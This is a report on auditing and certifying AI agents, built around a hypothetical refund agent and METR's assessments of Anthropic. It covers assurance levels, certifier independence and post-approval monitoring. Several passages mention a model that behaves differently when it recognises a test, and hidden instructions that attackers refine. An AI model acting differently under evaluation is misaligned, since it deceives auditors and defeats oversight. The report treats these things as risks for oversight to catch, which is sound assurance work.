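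An audit can combine these types of access. The refund agent's certifier could have white-box access to the payment code and black-box access to the language model, which may be all the vendor has. This combination suits a check of the 200-euro limit, which depends on the code. It is less suited to checking whether the model behaves differently when it detects a possible test, because some of the best evidence for that comes from inside the model.

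### Four levels of assurance

Financial auditors distinguish limited assurance from reasonable assurance. For limited assurance, the auditor reports that they found nothing to suggest a claim is wrong. For reasonable assurance, the auditor must do enough work to state with high but not absolute confidence that the claim is right. An auditor who found no unauthorised refunds after two days of chatting with the refund agent could give limited assurance, but not reasonable assurance, that such refunds occur in fewer than 1 run in 1,000.

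Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (limited, moderate, high and very high) for audits of frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable systems. In the table, each level includes the access given at the levels below it, and the last row gives their forecasts from January 2026.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | A few weeks to a few months | Several months or more | Several years | Continuous |
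| Access | Black-box access to several versions; limited internal information about the system | Grey-box access; safety documents, computing records and interviews across departments | White-box access to all models; any system, process or decision | Tamper-evident records, hardware and sites, at short notice |
| Methods | Private tests, limited attacks, document review | Rerunning company tests, extensive attacks, matching tested and deployed models | Automated monitoring, study of models' internals, review of major decisions as they happen | Hardware checks, several independent teams, attacks on the verification methods themselves |
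| Can detect | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in safeguards | Negligence, selective reporting, gaps between policy and practice in the areas sampled | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs |
| Cannot detect | Abilities that take skill to bring out; undisclosed systems; intentional concealment | Problems outside the sample; long-running concealment; sophisticated fraud | Extremely sophisticated deception; compromised hardware supply chains | Entirely new evasion methods; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |
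| Estimated cost | $300,000 to $600,000 | $1 million or more | Several million dollars a year | Several million dollars a year |
| Readiness | Achievable already | Early to mid-2026 | Possibly early 2027, with prompt investment | Possibly late 2027, with prompt investment |

Brundage and colleagues attach "very high uncertainty" to these cost estimates. An audit of the refund agent would be much narrower, so it should cost far less at a comparable depth. The extra money for level 2 mainly reduces how much the auditors rely on the company's word. At level 1, auditors take most of the company's statements at face value, and some other industries would not call the result an audit. At level 2, they base their conclusions mainly on evidence they gathered themselves, though they still assume the company is not actively deceiving them.

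METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has done assessments close to level 1. For Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had ten business days of access through an API, the interface other software uses to send requests to a model. It also had a questionnaire, an interview with one employee and Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary, but METR approved the final text.

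Short assessments like this often cannot show what a model is unable to do. When METR (2026) tested the earlier Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, it could not put an upper bound on the model's abilities without more hard tasks. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but it based that judgment partly on past trends and information from Anthropic.

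### How an auditor tests a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It breaks a main claim into narrower ones that are easier to check. The refund agent's vendor might claim that the agent cannot cost a shop more than 10,000 euros a day. The vendor could support this with three narrower claims: the payment code stops paying at 10,000 euros a day, every payment goes through that code, and only two named employees can change it.

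The auditor would first ask whether the main claim follows if all three supporting claims are true. It doesn't quite follow, because the agent could promise a customer money that the shop later has to pay by another route. The auditor would then look for evidence that a supporting claim is false. A single refund in the payment provider's records that never passed through the code would disprove the second claim. The auditor would also need to test the assumptions, such as that the daily total resets only once a day.

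In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development in any field. Its evidence included a survey of how its staff used the model. METR (2026) reviewed the argument, criticised the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. The argument also left out the possibility that AI could speed up AI research considerably before automating it completely.

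METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, because its own tests and the lack of public reports of such automation supported that conclusion. A certifier could also use this outside evidence, but it could not approve the safety case as Anthropic had written it. METR published its original review together with an updated one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, and it recommends reading the original. Certifiers should probably publish both versions too, because readers who see only the corrected argument can't tell how much the auditor had to fix.

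### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, used much deeper access to examine how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They saw data on computing power, headcount and the use of AI at the company. According to a METR passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the data also included measurements from different stages of training, benchmark scores for internal models and forecasts for a future model.

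METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was quite uncertain and would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. The main published evidence is an index that combines many benchmark scores. Since October 2025, the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it.

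Readers cannot check most of the evidence behind these conclusions. METR reports that Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The redactions included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR was free to share its main conclusions and say which findings depended on redacted evidence. Midway through the work, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. An auditor following Brundage and colleagues' advice would have asked for a justification and assumed the worst if there wasn't a good one.

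The access also let METR compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. Anthropic's safety policy has an early-warning threshold for AI research. Anthropic crosses this threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and if AI is a plausible cause (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). In August 2026, Anthropic's public risk report described the effect of AI as "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2 (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that exceeding 2 seemed plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

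METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. According to Cotra, Anthropic wrote in a securities filing in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

METR issued no certificate. A certifier would have had to decide whether Anthropic was above or below 2, which would have been difficult because the confidence interval for the published index includes many values on either side. METR could call a crossing "plausible" without deciding whether it had happened.

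There are also few agreed requirements to certify against. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that AI companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise to verify or disprove, and that outside investigators should focus on producing evidence. Cotra works at METR but was giving a personal view. The argument is persuasive for such claims, but it hardly applies to a claim such as the 200-euro limit.

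### Did the readiness forecasts hold up?

Brundage and colleagues expected level 2 to become feasible in early to mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in protecting trade secrets and standardising methods. Some of it happened on schedule in February and March 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, for a pilot described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

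The later Anthropic assessment came closer to level 2 in its duration, internal data and interviews. But it concerned one question at one company, and Anthropic withdrew the check on how it divided its computing power. Other reviews from the same autumn had far less information. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on Anthropic's own report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, although it requested no redactions. Level 2 therefore seems feasible, but a few months late and far from routine.

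Early 2027 now looks optimistic for level 3. In October, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). This is progress, but a level 3 auditor would need the authority to examine any system or decision for several years, and a company that can cancel a planned check has not granted that authority.

### Confidentiality and security

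Developers have good reasons to limit access. Anthropic told METR that the redactions removed information that could speed up other AI developers. Withholding this information protects Anthropic's business, but it may also protect the public if faster AI development is dangerous. Brundage and colleagues add that auditors who work for several companies could carry secrets between them, and that privacy and export laws restrict access to some material.

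Every auditor with deep access is another target for attackers. In March 2026, attackers stole a METR API key for public AI models and used it to spend a large amount of credits. In May, attackers tried and failed to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes that nobody accessed sensitive information, but it regarded both as near misses and spent more on security afterwards.

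Much of this risk goes away if auditors work on the company's premises and sensitive material stays there. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic has given six METR employees company equipment and workspace. Companies can also split an audit so that no single auditor sees everything, and make auditors liable for leaks. But a company may be able to learn auditors' private tests by watching what they do on its equipment. Brundage and colleagues want test environments that protect both sides. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried this with secure enclaves, which isolate a computation even from the computer's owner. They have done so only for small systems not in commercial use.

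These safeguards don't let readers examine the evidence themselves. When a UK parliamentary committee asked about the redactions in METR's report, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland replied that the company could not provide the missing material, and accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify (White, 2026). Brundage and colleagues suggest giving full reports to company boards and, in some cases, regulators. A reviewer can also compare the full and redacted versions and tell readers whether the cuts matter. Anthropic supplied both versions for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

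Secrecy is a smaller problem for a certificate with precise criteria. People rely on lift inspections without reading the inspector's notes, partly because the criteria are public and another inspector would usually reach the same result. Much of METR's redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, says in the EconoTimes report that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access. The refund agent's certifier could publish nearly everything except its attack texts and the details of fraud screening.

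### What could a certificate say at each level?

A level 1 certifier could issue a certificate only for behavior it can measure from outside, because a certificate has to do more than report that nobody found a problem. It could certify that version 4.2 made no more than 12 wrong payments in 1,000 representative requests, but it should not certify the 200-euro limit, because it has not read the payment code.

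Level 2 would be enough for most of the refund agent's requirements, because the certifier could read the payment code, match approvals with payments and confirm which version is live. The certificate would have to state the assumption that the vendor is not deceiving the certifier. A dishonest vendor could recognise a test account and switch it to a more careful model. The certifier can make this harder by sending people to shop under ordinary names and ask for refunds. For a frontier developer, a level 2 certificate could state that the company had followed its own release procedure for a particular model, but not that the company had disclosed all its models.

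A claim about a whole company over time, such as that a developer has disclosed every training run above an agreed size, needs level 3. Level 4 would support the same claim for readers who expect the company to cheat whenever it can, such as a rival government checking compliance with a treaty. Neither level makes sense for the refund agent. If the payment system limits refunds to 10,000 euros a day, the shop can lose at most 3.65 million euros a year through the agent, and the audit alone could cost about that much.

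## Who may certify, who pays, and who checks the certifiers?

The second retailer relies on a certifier because it cannot test the refund agent itself, but it usually cannot judge the certifier either. The standard solution is for another body to check the certifier. Even so, certificates have failed badly, including in schemes where the assessed company paid the assessor or did much of the assessment itself.

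### The chain behind a certificate

The standard-setter writes the standard, the accreditation body accredits the certifier, and the certifier certifies the agent's vendor. The UK's accreditation body is the UK Accreditation Service (UKAS). Accreditation bodies in different countries also evaluate one another.

A certificate for the refund agent would fall under ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for bodies that certify products, processes and services. Under this standard, a certifier may not design, make or sell the products it certifies, or advise its clients on them. Someone who took no part in the evaluation must decide whether to certify the product. The certifier must also keep looking for threats to its impartiality, hold insurance or reserves against its liabilities, and handle complaints and appeals.

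Certifiers of management systems follow ISO/IEC 17021-1, which forbids them from offering consultancy. A person who has advised a client on its management system may not audit that system for two years afterwards. The certifier audits in two stages, returns at least once a year and renews the certificate after three years. The standard classes the client's fee as a potential threat to impartiality but leaves the certifier to manage it.

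ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds requirements for certifiers of AI management systems, such as what their auditors must know about AI and how much time an audit needs. It does not cover certificates for AI products. A certifier accredited under it has shown that it can judge how a vendor governs AI, but it may still be unable to design and score 2,995 refund conversations.

### Why the roles are usually separate

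An organization that writes a standard and also sells certificates has a reason to write requirements that its customers can easily meet, or that only it can assess. A tester who also decides whether to grant the certificate has to judge whether their own tests were good enough. An insurer that issues certificates might approve weak agents to sell policies, or interpret a certificate's conditions strictly after a loss to avoid paying.

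There are many exceptions. ISO/IEC 17065 lets one organisation both test and certify a product, provided that the people who decide on certification did not do the testing. Underwriters Laboratories, which started with fire insurers' money in the 1890s, wrote safety standards and certified products against them for over a century. BSI, the UK's national standards body, also sells an algorithm-auditing service. *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), a policy paper from the UK's science and technology department (DSIT), gives that service as an example. AIUC, the company behind AIUC-1, combines several roles too. In a new field there may be nobody else to take on these roles, but when one organisation holds several of them, outsiders are less likely to notice a requirement that is too weak.

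### When the vendor pays and chooses

Suppose the refund agent narrowly fails its assessment. If the certifier rejects it, the vendor goes elsewhere and the certifier loses 20,000 euros in later fees. If the certifier approves it, there is a 5 percent chance of discovery, which would cost the certifier 200,000 euros in claims and lost business. The expected cost of leniency is therefore 10,000 euros, half the fees it would keep. The figures are invented, but they illustrate how a remedy could work, by reducing the income at stake, raising the chance of discovery, or increasing the penalty.

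This matters even if the certifier is honest. Some of version 4.2's 31 wrong refusals would be debatable, and a certifier that wants to keep its client may accept the vendor's explanation of them more readily. The vendor can also ask several certifiers how they would count such cases before it hires one.

Brundage and colleagues support fixing the auditor's fee in advance, whatever the result, but think this is insufficient because an auditor may still expect a favourable report to bring future work. Auditors who take no money from a developer can face the same pressure if they need its permission to examine the next model. The conflict is worse when auditors also sell other services to the companies they audit. Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron before it collapsed, earned about $27 million from Enron for consulting and $25 million for the audit.

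### TRUSTe's privacy seals

TRUSTe sold seals that websites displayed to reassure visitors about privacy. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, tested whether sites with a seal were safer than sites without one. A seal is informative only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. Edelman judged trustworthiness using data from the company SiteAdvisor, whose software entered a new email address in each web form and counted the resulting junk mail. The software also installed each site's downloads on a separate virtual computer and scanned for spyware.

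The first version of Edelman's study covered more than 500,000 popular sites. *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* reports that 5.4 percent of the sites certified by TRUSTe were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5 percent of the others. At these rates, an untrustworthy site was about 2.2 times as likely as a trustworthy one to have the seal. In the 2009 version, a substantial difference remained when only complex commercial sites were compared.

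TRUSTe relied mainly on what sites said about themselves and on users' complaints. Some of its rules, such as the one requiring a way to unsubscribe from emails, only repeated the law. It received 3,416 complaints from January 2003 onwards and concluded that none required a site to change anything. In ten years, it revoked two certificates. In 2004 it investigated Gratis Internet and found nothing wrong, but New York's attorney general later discovered that Gratis had sold the personal details of 7.2 million users despite promising not to.

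TRUSTe replied that SiteAdvisor was not an authority on privacy and sometimes erred towards calling sites untrustworthy, whereas TRUSTe's own programme would err in the other direction. The reply is partly fair, because Edelman, who sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, acknowledges that a site could send its users hundreds of emails a week without breaking TRUSTe's rules. The study therefore shows that the seal meant less than most visitors probably assumed, but it does not show that TRUSTe misapplied its rules.

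Edelman (2006) points out that certifiers are unlikely to be strict if they earn money only for the certificates they issue. But sites also paid for a rival seal, BBBOnline, which had somewhat stricter requirements and provided a little useful information, so payment by the client evidently doesn't always make a certificate worthless.

Edelman suggests that some buyers are slow to learn to ignore a bad seal, so a certifier that earns a good reputation by starting with reputable clients can use it to sell seals to worse ones for years.

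The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, eventually took action against TRUSTe over a different failure, alleging that it had skipped more than 1,000 promised annual recertifications between 2006 and 2013 and had misrepresented itself as a non-profit. TRUSTe paid $200,000 without admitting wrongdoing. The final order described by the FTC (2015) forbids TRUSTe to misrepresent its certification process but does not address who pays it.

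### PIP's breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical silicone it had declared. Its certifier was TÜV Rheinland, a German company that a public authority had designated as a "notified body" to assess medical devices. TÜV Rheinland checked PIP's quality system and design documents. It visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance, which gave PIP time to hide the industrial silicone.

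TÜV Rheinland did not test the implants or examine PIP's business records. In a German court case, a patient argued that invoices and delivery notes would have revealed the fraud. French government inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010, when hundreds of thousands of women around the world already had the implants.

Courts disagreed about the certifier's responsibility. In 2017, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records, but did have to act on signs that a device might not meet the requirements. In 2021, a Paris appeal court found that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent. The EU's medical device rules now require a surprise audit at least once every five years, including tests on a sample of devices.

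The PIP case shows the risk of certifying a product mainly from its maker's documents. An auditor of the refund agent can reduce that risk by checking the payment provider's records, which the vendor cannot rewrite before the audit.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies American aircraft but delegates much of the checking to the manufacturers' own employees. Brundage and colleagues recount that by the time of the 737 MAX, Boeing certified 96 percent of the aircraft's parts itself. Some Boeing employees were supposed to represent the FAA's interests, but in internal surveys 39 percent of them reported undue pressure from management and 29 percent feared consequences if they raised safety concerns.

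Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor. Boeing had made MCAS more powerful during development. An international panel of aviation authorities later found that the documents submitted to the FAA did not include an evaluation of MCAS as a complete, integrated function. The FAA could still refuse approval, but it lacked some of the information it needed to make that decision.

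Boeing redesigned MCAS to compare two sensors, and a 2020 law limited self-certification of safety-critical systems and strengthened whistleblower protections. Paying the certifier differently would not have solved this problem, because the FAA is a public agency that Boeing did not choose. An AI certifier could face a similar problem if it let the vendor design, run and score most of the tests.

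### Remedies and what they cost

The most direct remedy for certifier shopping is to have a neutral body assign the auditor. A 2013 study by Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan tested this with pollution audits in Gujarat, India. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had some of their readings checked. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories reduced their pollution. Because the experiment combined several changes, it does not show how much assignment contributed. An assigned auditor may also know little about AI agents, and developers will worry about showing trade secrets to someone they did not choose.

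Brundage and colleagues list insurers, funds run by regulators, industry levies and business customers as other possible payers, but recommend none of them yet because there is little evidence on how well they work. They see particular promise in insurers, which lose money if an assessment is too optimistic. But insurers may care only about the losses they cover. The shop's insurer, for example, might care a great deal about wrong payments but not about the 31 customers who should have received a refund.

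Audit firms in other fields often consider their independence threatened if one client provides more than 10 or 15 percent of their fees. This limit is hard to apply to frontier AI because there are so few developers. A firm with five clients that pay equal amounts gets 20 percent of its fees from each.

Cooling-off periods, which stop people from moving straight between a developer and its auditor, can also exclude many of the people who best understand frontier models, because they have recently worked for the companies that build them. Some still own shares in those companies. Brundage and colleagues would let recent employees do narrow technical work in an audit, but not lead it, and would bar lead auditors from holding shares directly in the audited company.

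Liability makes careless approval more expensive, but court rulings can take years. The Paris ruling against TÜV Rheinland came eleven years after inspectors discovered the fraud. An auditor that earns a small fee could also face claims far larger than its assets, and might sensibly refuse to examine the riskiest systems. Brundage and colleagues suggest legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow good practice, as long as at least one of the developer and the auditor remains responsible.

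Publishing refusals, withdrawn applications and revoked certificates would make it harder for a vendor to move quietly from a strict certifier to a lenient one. It would also have drawn attention to TRUSTe's two revocations much sooner. But it would deter some vendors from applying, and others might sue over a published refusal. CDEI found that sustainability schemes already face a trade-off between being transparent and keeping certification affordable.

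### An auditor of auditors

After Enron's collapse, the US created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the auditors of listed companies. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar non-profit for frontier AI. It would set standards for auditors, accredit them, inspect their work, and fine them or withdraw their accreditation after serious failures. A government would approve its standards, but it could attract experts by paying more than government salaries.

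This would go further than accreditation based mainly on a certifier's procedures and competence. The new body could give a second auditor the same access as the first and check whether they reach the same conclusion. In the earlier example, if the body repeated one audit in ten and the repeat audits caught every false approval, the chance of discovery would rise from 5 to 14.5 percent. The expected cost of leniency would rise to 29,000 euros, more than the 20,000 euros at stake.

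The body would need legislation, scarce experts and protection from the industry it oversees. Brundage and colleagues recommend several sources of funding, many board members from outside AI and auditing, and a role for more than one government in choosing the board. Even with these safeguards, inspections can expose poor audits without ending them. The PCAOB's record is mixed, and its inspections have repeatedly found auditors who follow procedures mechanically and could miss larger problems.

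### The UK's roadmap

The UK has started with the people who do the assessing. DSIT's roadmap of September 2025 compared three ways to improve the work of independent AI assessors:

- certifying or registering individual professionals
- certifying the processes they use, such as a bias audit
- accrediting the firms that employ them

Certification of AI products was outside its scope.

DSIT preferred professionalisation in the near term. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro?* (2025), this usually involves training or certification, and can include codes of conduct, membership bodies and standardised practices. DSIT expected it to help firms show that their staff were qualified and to give newcomers a clearer route into the work. It thought the market was too immature for the other two options, process certification and accreditation. Certifying processes could suggest a consensus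 on methods that doesn't exist, and would poorly suit firms that combine methods differently for each client. Accreditation needs standards to accredit against, and there were few. UKAS was still piloting accreditation for bodies that certify against ISO/IEC 42001. DSIT also thought it might be premature to set up a regulated professional body straight away.

The accountancy body ICAEW welcomed the attention to independence and ethics. ICAEW's *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* (2025) notes that assessors can already use ISAE 3000, a general assurance standard, though it is debatable whether that is enough.

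The preference for professionalisation makes sense if incompetence is the main problem. But qualifications do not change who pays, and better-qualified inspectors would not have helped much at PIP if they had still announced every visit.

Progress since then has been slow. The government launched a consortium in June 2026, led by BCS, the professional body for computing, for an initial year. Its members include UKAS and BSI, according to BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*. The consortium is to produce a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework and requirements for access to information. It is also considering a professional register, and BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* lists the choice between certification and registration among the open questions.

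In September, techUK's *One year on* (2026) reported that the sector still had no agreed competency framework and no professional body to set standards. DSIT had planned to open an £11 million innovation fund to applicants in spring 2026. *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026), an OECD database entry, listed the fund as active in July, but in September techUK was still discussing what it should prioritise "as it opens for applications". The National Physical Laboratory has launched a Centre for AI Measurement to support the same goals.

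On 30 November, *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure* (Buckley, 2026) said that delivery of the roadmap was well under way. Buckley works for techUK, a trade association that leads the consortium's industry advisory group, so this is a participant's view.

### Too few assessors

Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people worked full time on independent safety evaluations of frontier AI. The UK's wider AI assurance sector employs about 12,500 people, but independent assessors are a fairly small part of it. Firms told DSIT that they struggle to find people who understand machine learning, law, governance and standards. They train many auditors themselves because useful courses are scarce or expensive.

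Strict entry rules could make the shortage worse. If accreditation costs a certifier 60,000 euros a year, it adds 200 euros to each audit for a firm that does 300 a year, but 10,000 euros for one that does six. Brundage and colleagues note that a few large organisations dominate product testing, partly because they can spread the cost of many accreditations. Small vendors can lose out as well. DSIT cites a 2021 survey on the Common Criteria, a certification scheme for secure technology, in which approval took six months to a year on average and many firms opted out because of the cost.

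If entry requirements are low, careless certifiers can undercut careful ones. CDEI warns of this race to the bottom but also expects start-ups to bring better assessment methods, and it recommends considering both when setting the requirements.

The strictest rules could apply to whoever signs the certificate. A lead auditor would take responsibility for the whole audit, and small firms could run specialised tests as subcontractors without full accreditation, as Brundage and colleagues suggest for unaccredited experts. An accreditation body could also approve a small certifier for a narrow field, such as customer-service agents with limited spending power.

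TÜV Rheinland was a large, established certifier with a public designation, so it would probably have passed almost any entry test. Regulators with limited money may therefore get more from repeating some of a certifier's audits than from making it harder to become a certifier.

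## How should conformity be monitored after approval?

The certifier approves the refund agent as it was during the audit, and the agent may have changed by the time a customer uses it. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. Someone therefore has to keep checking whether the certificate is still true, and tell the people relying on it when it isn't.

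### Why approvals go out of date

Changes after approval can come from the model supplier, the vendor or the shop. If the vendor rents its language model, the supplier may retire the release that the auditor tested, forcing the vendor to move to a newer one. The vendor also changes the agent itself, perhaps by rewording its instructions after complaints or adding a tool that issues gift vouchers. The shop may rewrite its return policy or start selling in another country.

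The agent can also become less safe without any change to its files, and comparing digital fingerprints would not detect this. In January, for example, many customers want to return presents that somebody else bought, and the auditor may have tested few requests like that. A hidden instruction that failed during the audit may also work three months later, after attackers have improved its wording.

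### Validity conditions

A validity condition is an assumption that must stay true for an assessment's conclusion to hold. It is most useful when it comes with a way to check it and a consequence if it fails. For example, software can check every hour that the live model is the release listed in the annex. If it isn't, the shop can send all refunds to employees until the certifier has reviewed the change. It is harder to check that customers still resemble those in the test. The shop could track the share of requests that concern gifts and the share that arrive in other languages, and ask for a review if either share doubles.

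The certificate also depends on the agent behaving with customers as it did in the tests. In testing, version 4.2 wrongly paid 9 of 1,000 ordinary requests. If a random sample of 1,000 live requests contained 25 wrong payments, a gap that large would occur by chance less than 1 percent of the time. The customers might differ from those represented in the tests, or the model might have recognised the tests and behaved differently during them. The certifier could act without knowing which, because the condition would have failed in either case.

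No single kind of check covers all these conditions. Brundage and colleagues recommend periodic deep reviews for things that change slowly, such as governance and safety culture, extra reviews after major events, and continuous automated monitoring for things that change fast. For the refund agent, an annual review could find that employees have started approving large refunds without reading them, which no fingerprint would show, but it would come far too late to catch a model switch in March. A serious fraud or a new release should prompt a review without waiting for the annual one.

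### Which changes need a new certificate?

The specimen certificate expires on any change to the model, instructions, tools or refund limit. This is safe, but it gives the vendor a reason to leave small faults unfixed, because correcting one sentence in the instructions would invalidate the certificate.

Under a more practical rule, the vendor needs a new certification only if a change widens what the agent may do, for whom, or in what circumstances. If a change does none of these but could alter the result of any test or inspection behind the certificate, the certifier repeats the affected tests and inspections. For any other change, the vendor only has to keep a record.

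| Change | Response |
|---|---|
| New colours in the chat window | Record it |
| Reworded instructions or a revised return policy | Partial retest: ordinary requests, unauthorised refunds, hidden instructions and escalation |
| Rewritten payment code with the same limit | Partial retest: inspect the code again and repeat the attempts to exceed the limit, pay twice and pay after a stop |
| New release of the language model | Partial retest: repeat every test of the agent's behavior, but keep the inspection of the payment code |
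| A limit of 500 euros, a voucher tool, or service in Polish | New certification |

The table does not cover new attacks, because the agent has not changed. The certifier should try a new attack on the agent as soon as it learns of one. Emergency fixes also need an exception. The vendor should be free to lower the refund limit immediately and tell the certifier afterwards. However, a lower limit sends more requests to employees, who may then read each one less carefully.

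The vendor will usually be the first to classify a change, and it saves money by calling the change minor. The certifier should therefore see the full list of changes and examine some of those that the vendor merely recorded. Feng and colleagues would allow faster renewal of their autonomy certificates after minor updates, which would make it less expensive for vendors to classify changes honestly.

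Small changes can also add up. Suppose each of five updates raises the share of wrong payments by 0.2 percentage points, too little for a short test to detect. Together they raise it by 1 percentage point, which would take version 4.2 from 0.9 percent to 1.9 percent, just under the 2 percent limit. The certifier should compare each new version with the one it originally certified as well as with the previous one.

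Supplier updates need to be covered by a contract as well as a rule. Article 25(4) of the EU's AI Act, as amended in July 2026, requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the text. The refund agent is probably not high-risk under the Act, but its certifier could still ask for a similar agreement, including two months' notice before a supplier withdraws a model release.

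### Changes approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices, lets manufacturers get approval for some changes before making them. A manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan together with the device. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes its three parts, which the FDA kept when it reissued the guidance in August 2025:

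- a description of the specific changes the manufacturer plans to make
- a protocol for developing, testing and introducing them, with acceptance criteria set beforehand
- an assessment of their benefits and risks, and of how the manufacturer will reduce the risks

A manufacturer can introduce a later change without a new submission if the change is in the plan and the manufacturer follows the protocol. A planned change that departs from the protocol, for example by failing its acceptance criteria, will probably need a new submission first. Introducing such a change without one would generally make the device "adulterated and misbranded", and the FDA could seize it or seek an injunction. Changes to the plan itself usually need authorisation too.

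The FDA recommends that a change plan include only a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. Principles that the FDA published with the Canadian and UK regulators add that planned changes should stay within the device's original intended use, and that the manufacturer should be able to detect and reverse a change that performs badly. They also include checking whether cumulative changes remain appropriate. Under US law, when a device is cleared because it resembles an earlier one, the comparison must use the earlier device as it was before any changes under its plan, unless the FDA has since cleared the changed version in a new submission.

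Under Article 3(23) of the AI Act, a change is a "substantial modification" if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment and it either affects compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or alters the system's intended purpose. Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment after such a modification. For systems that continue to learn in use, the same article exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation.

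The main difference is that the FDA has to authorise the plan, whereas many providers under the AI Act assess their own systems and so would judge their own plans. The Act also gives much less detail about how specific a plan must be. In June, the European Commission's AI Office was still developing guidelines on substantial modification, according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026).

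An exemption for older AI systems may give their providers a reason to postpone significant design changes, including ones that would make the systems safer. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that a high-risk system lawfully on the market before the new rules apply can generally stay there without meeting them until its design changes significantly.

The refund agent's certifier could borrow the FDA's approach. The vendor might list two planned changes, a shorter return deadline and a move to the next release of the same model. The protocol would require the vendor to pass new tests run by the certifier, release the new version in stages, and restore the old one if anything goes wrong. This approach suits the deadline change better than the model change, because the vendor can describe exactly how the deadline will change but cannot know how its supplier's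 next model will behave. For the model change, nearly all the protection has to come from the tests.

Frequent updates weaken that protection. If each test has a 5 percent chance of passing an agent that fails at exactly the permitted rate, and a vendor submits twelve such versions in a year, there is a 46 percent chance that at least one passes. A vendor would be unlucky to produce twelve such versions, but the calculation shows why testing before each update cannot replace monitoring afterwards.

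### How quickly would log checks reveal a bad update?

Suppose an update raises the rate of unauthorised refunds from 1 in 1,000 runs, the most the certificate permits, to 1 in 200. At 5,000 runs a day, the shop now makes 25 unauthorised refunds a day instead of 5. The certifier reads 100 randomly chosen logs each day.

The certifier has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one violation after checking about 600 logs, or six days' worth, by the same formula as for clean runs before approval. By then the agent will have made roughly 150 unauthorised refunds, worth up to 30,000 euros. If the certifier checked the logs only every three months, as in the specimen certificate, the agent could make more than 2,000 such refunds before anyone noticed.

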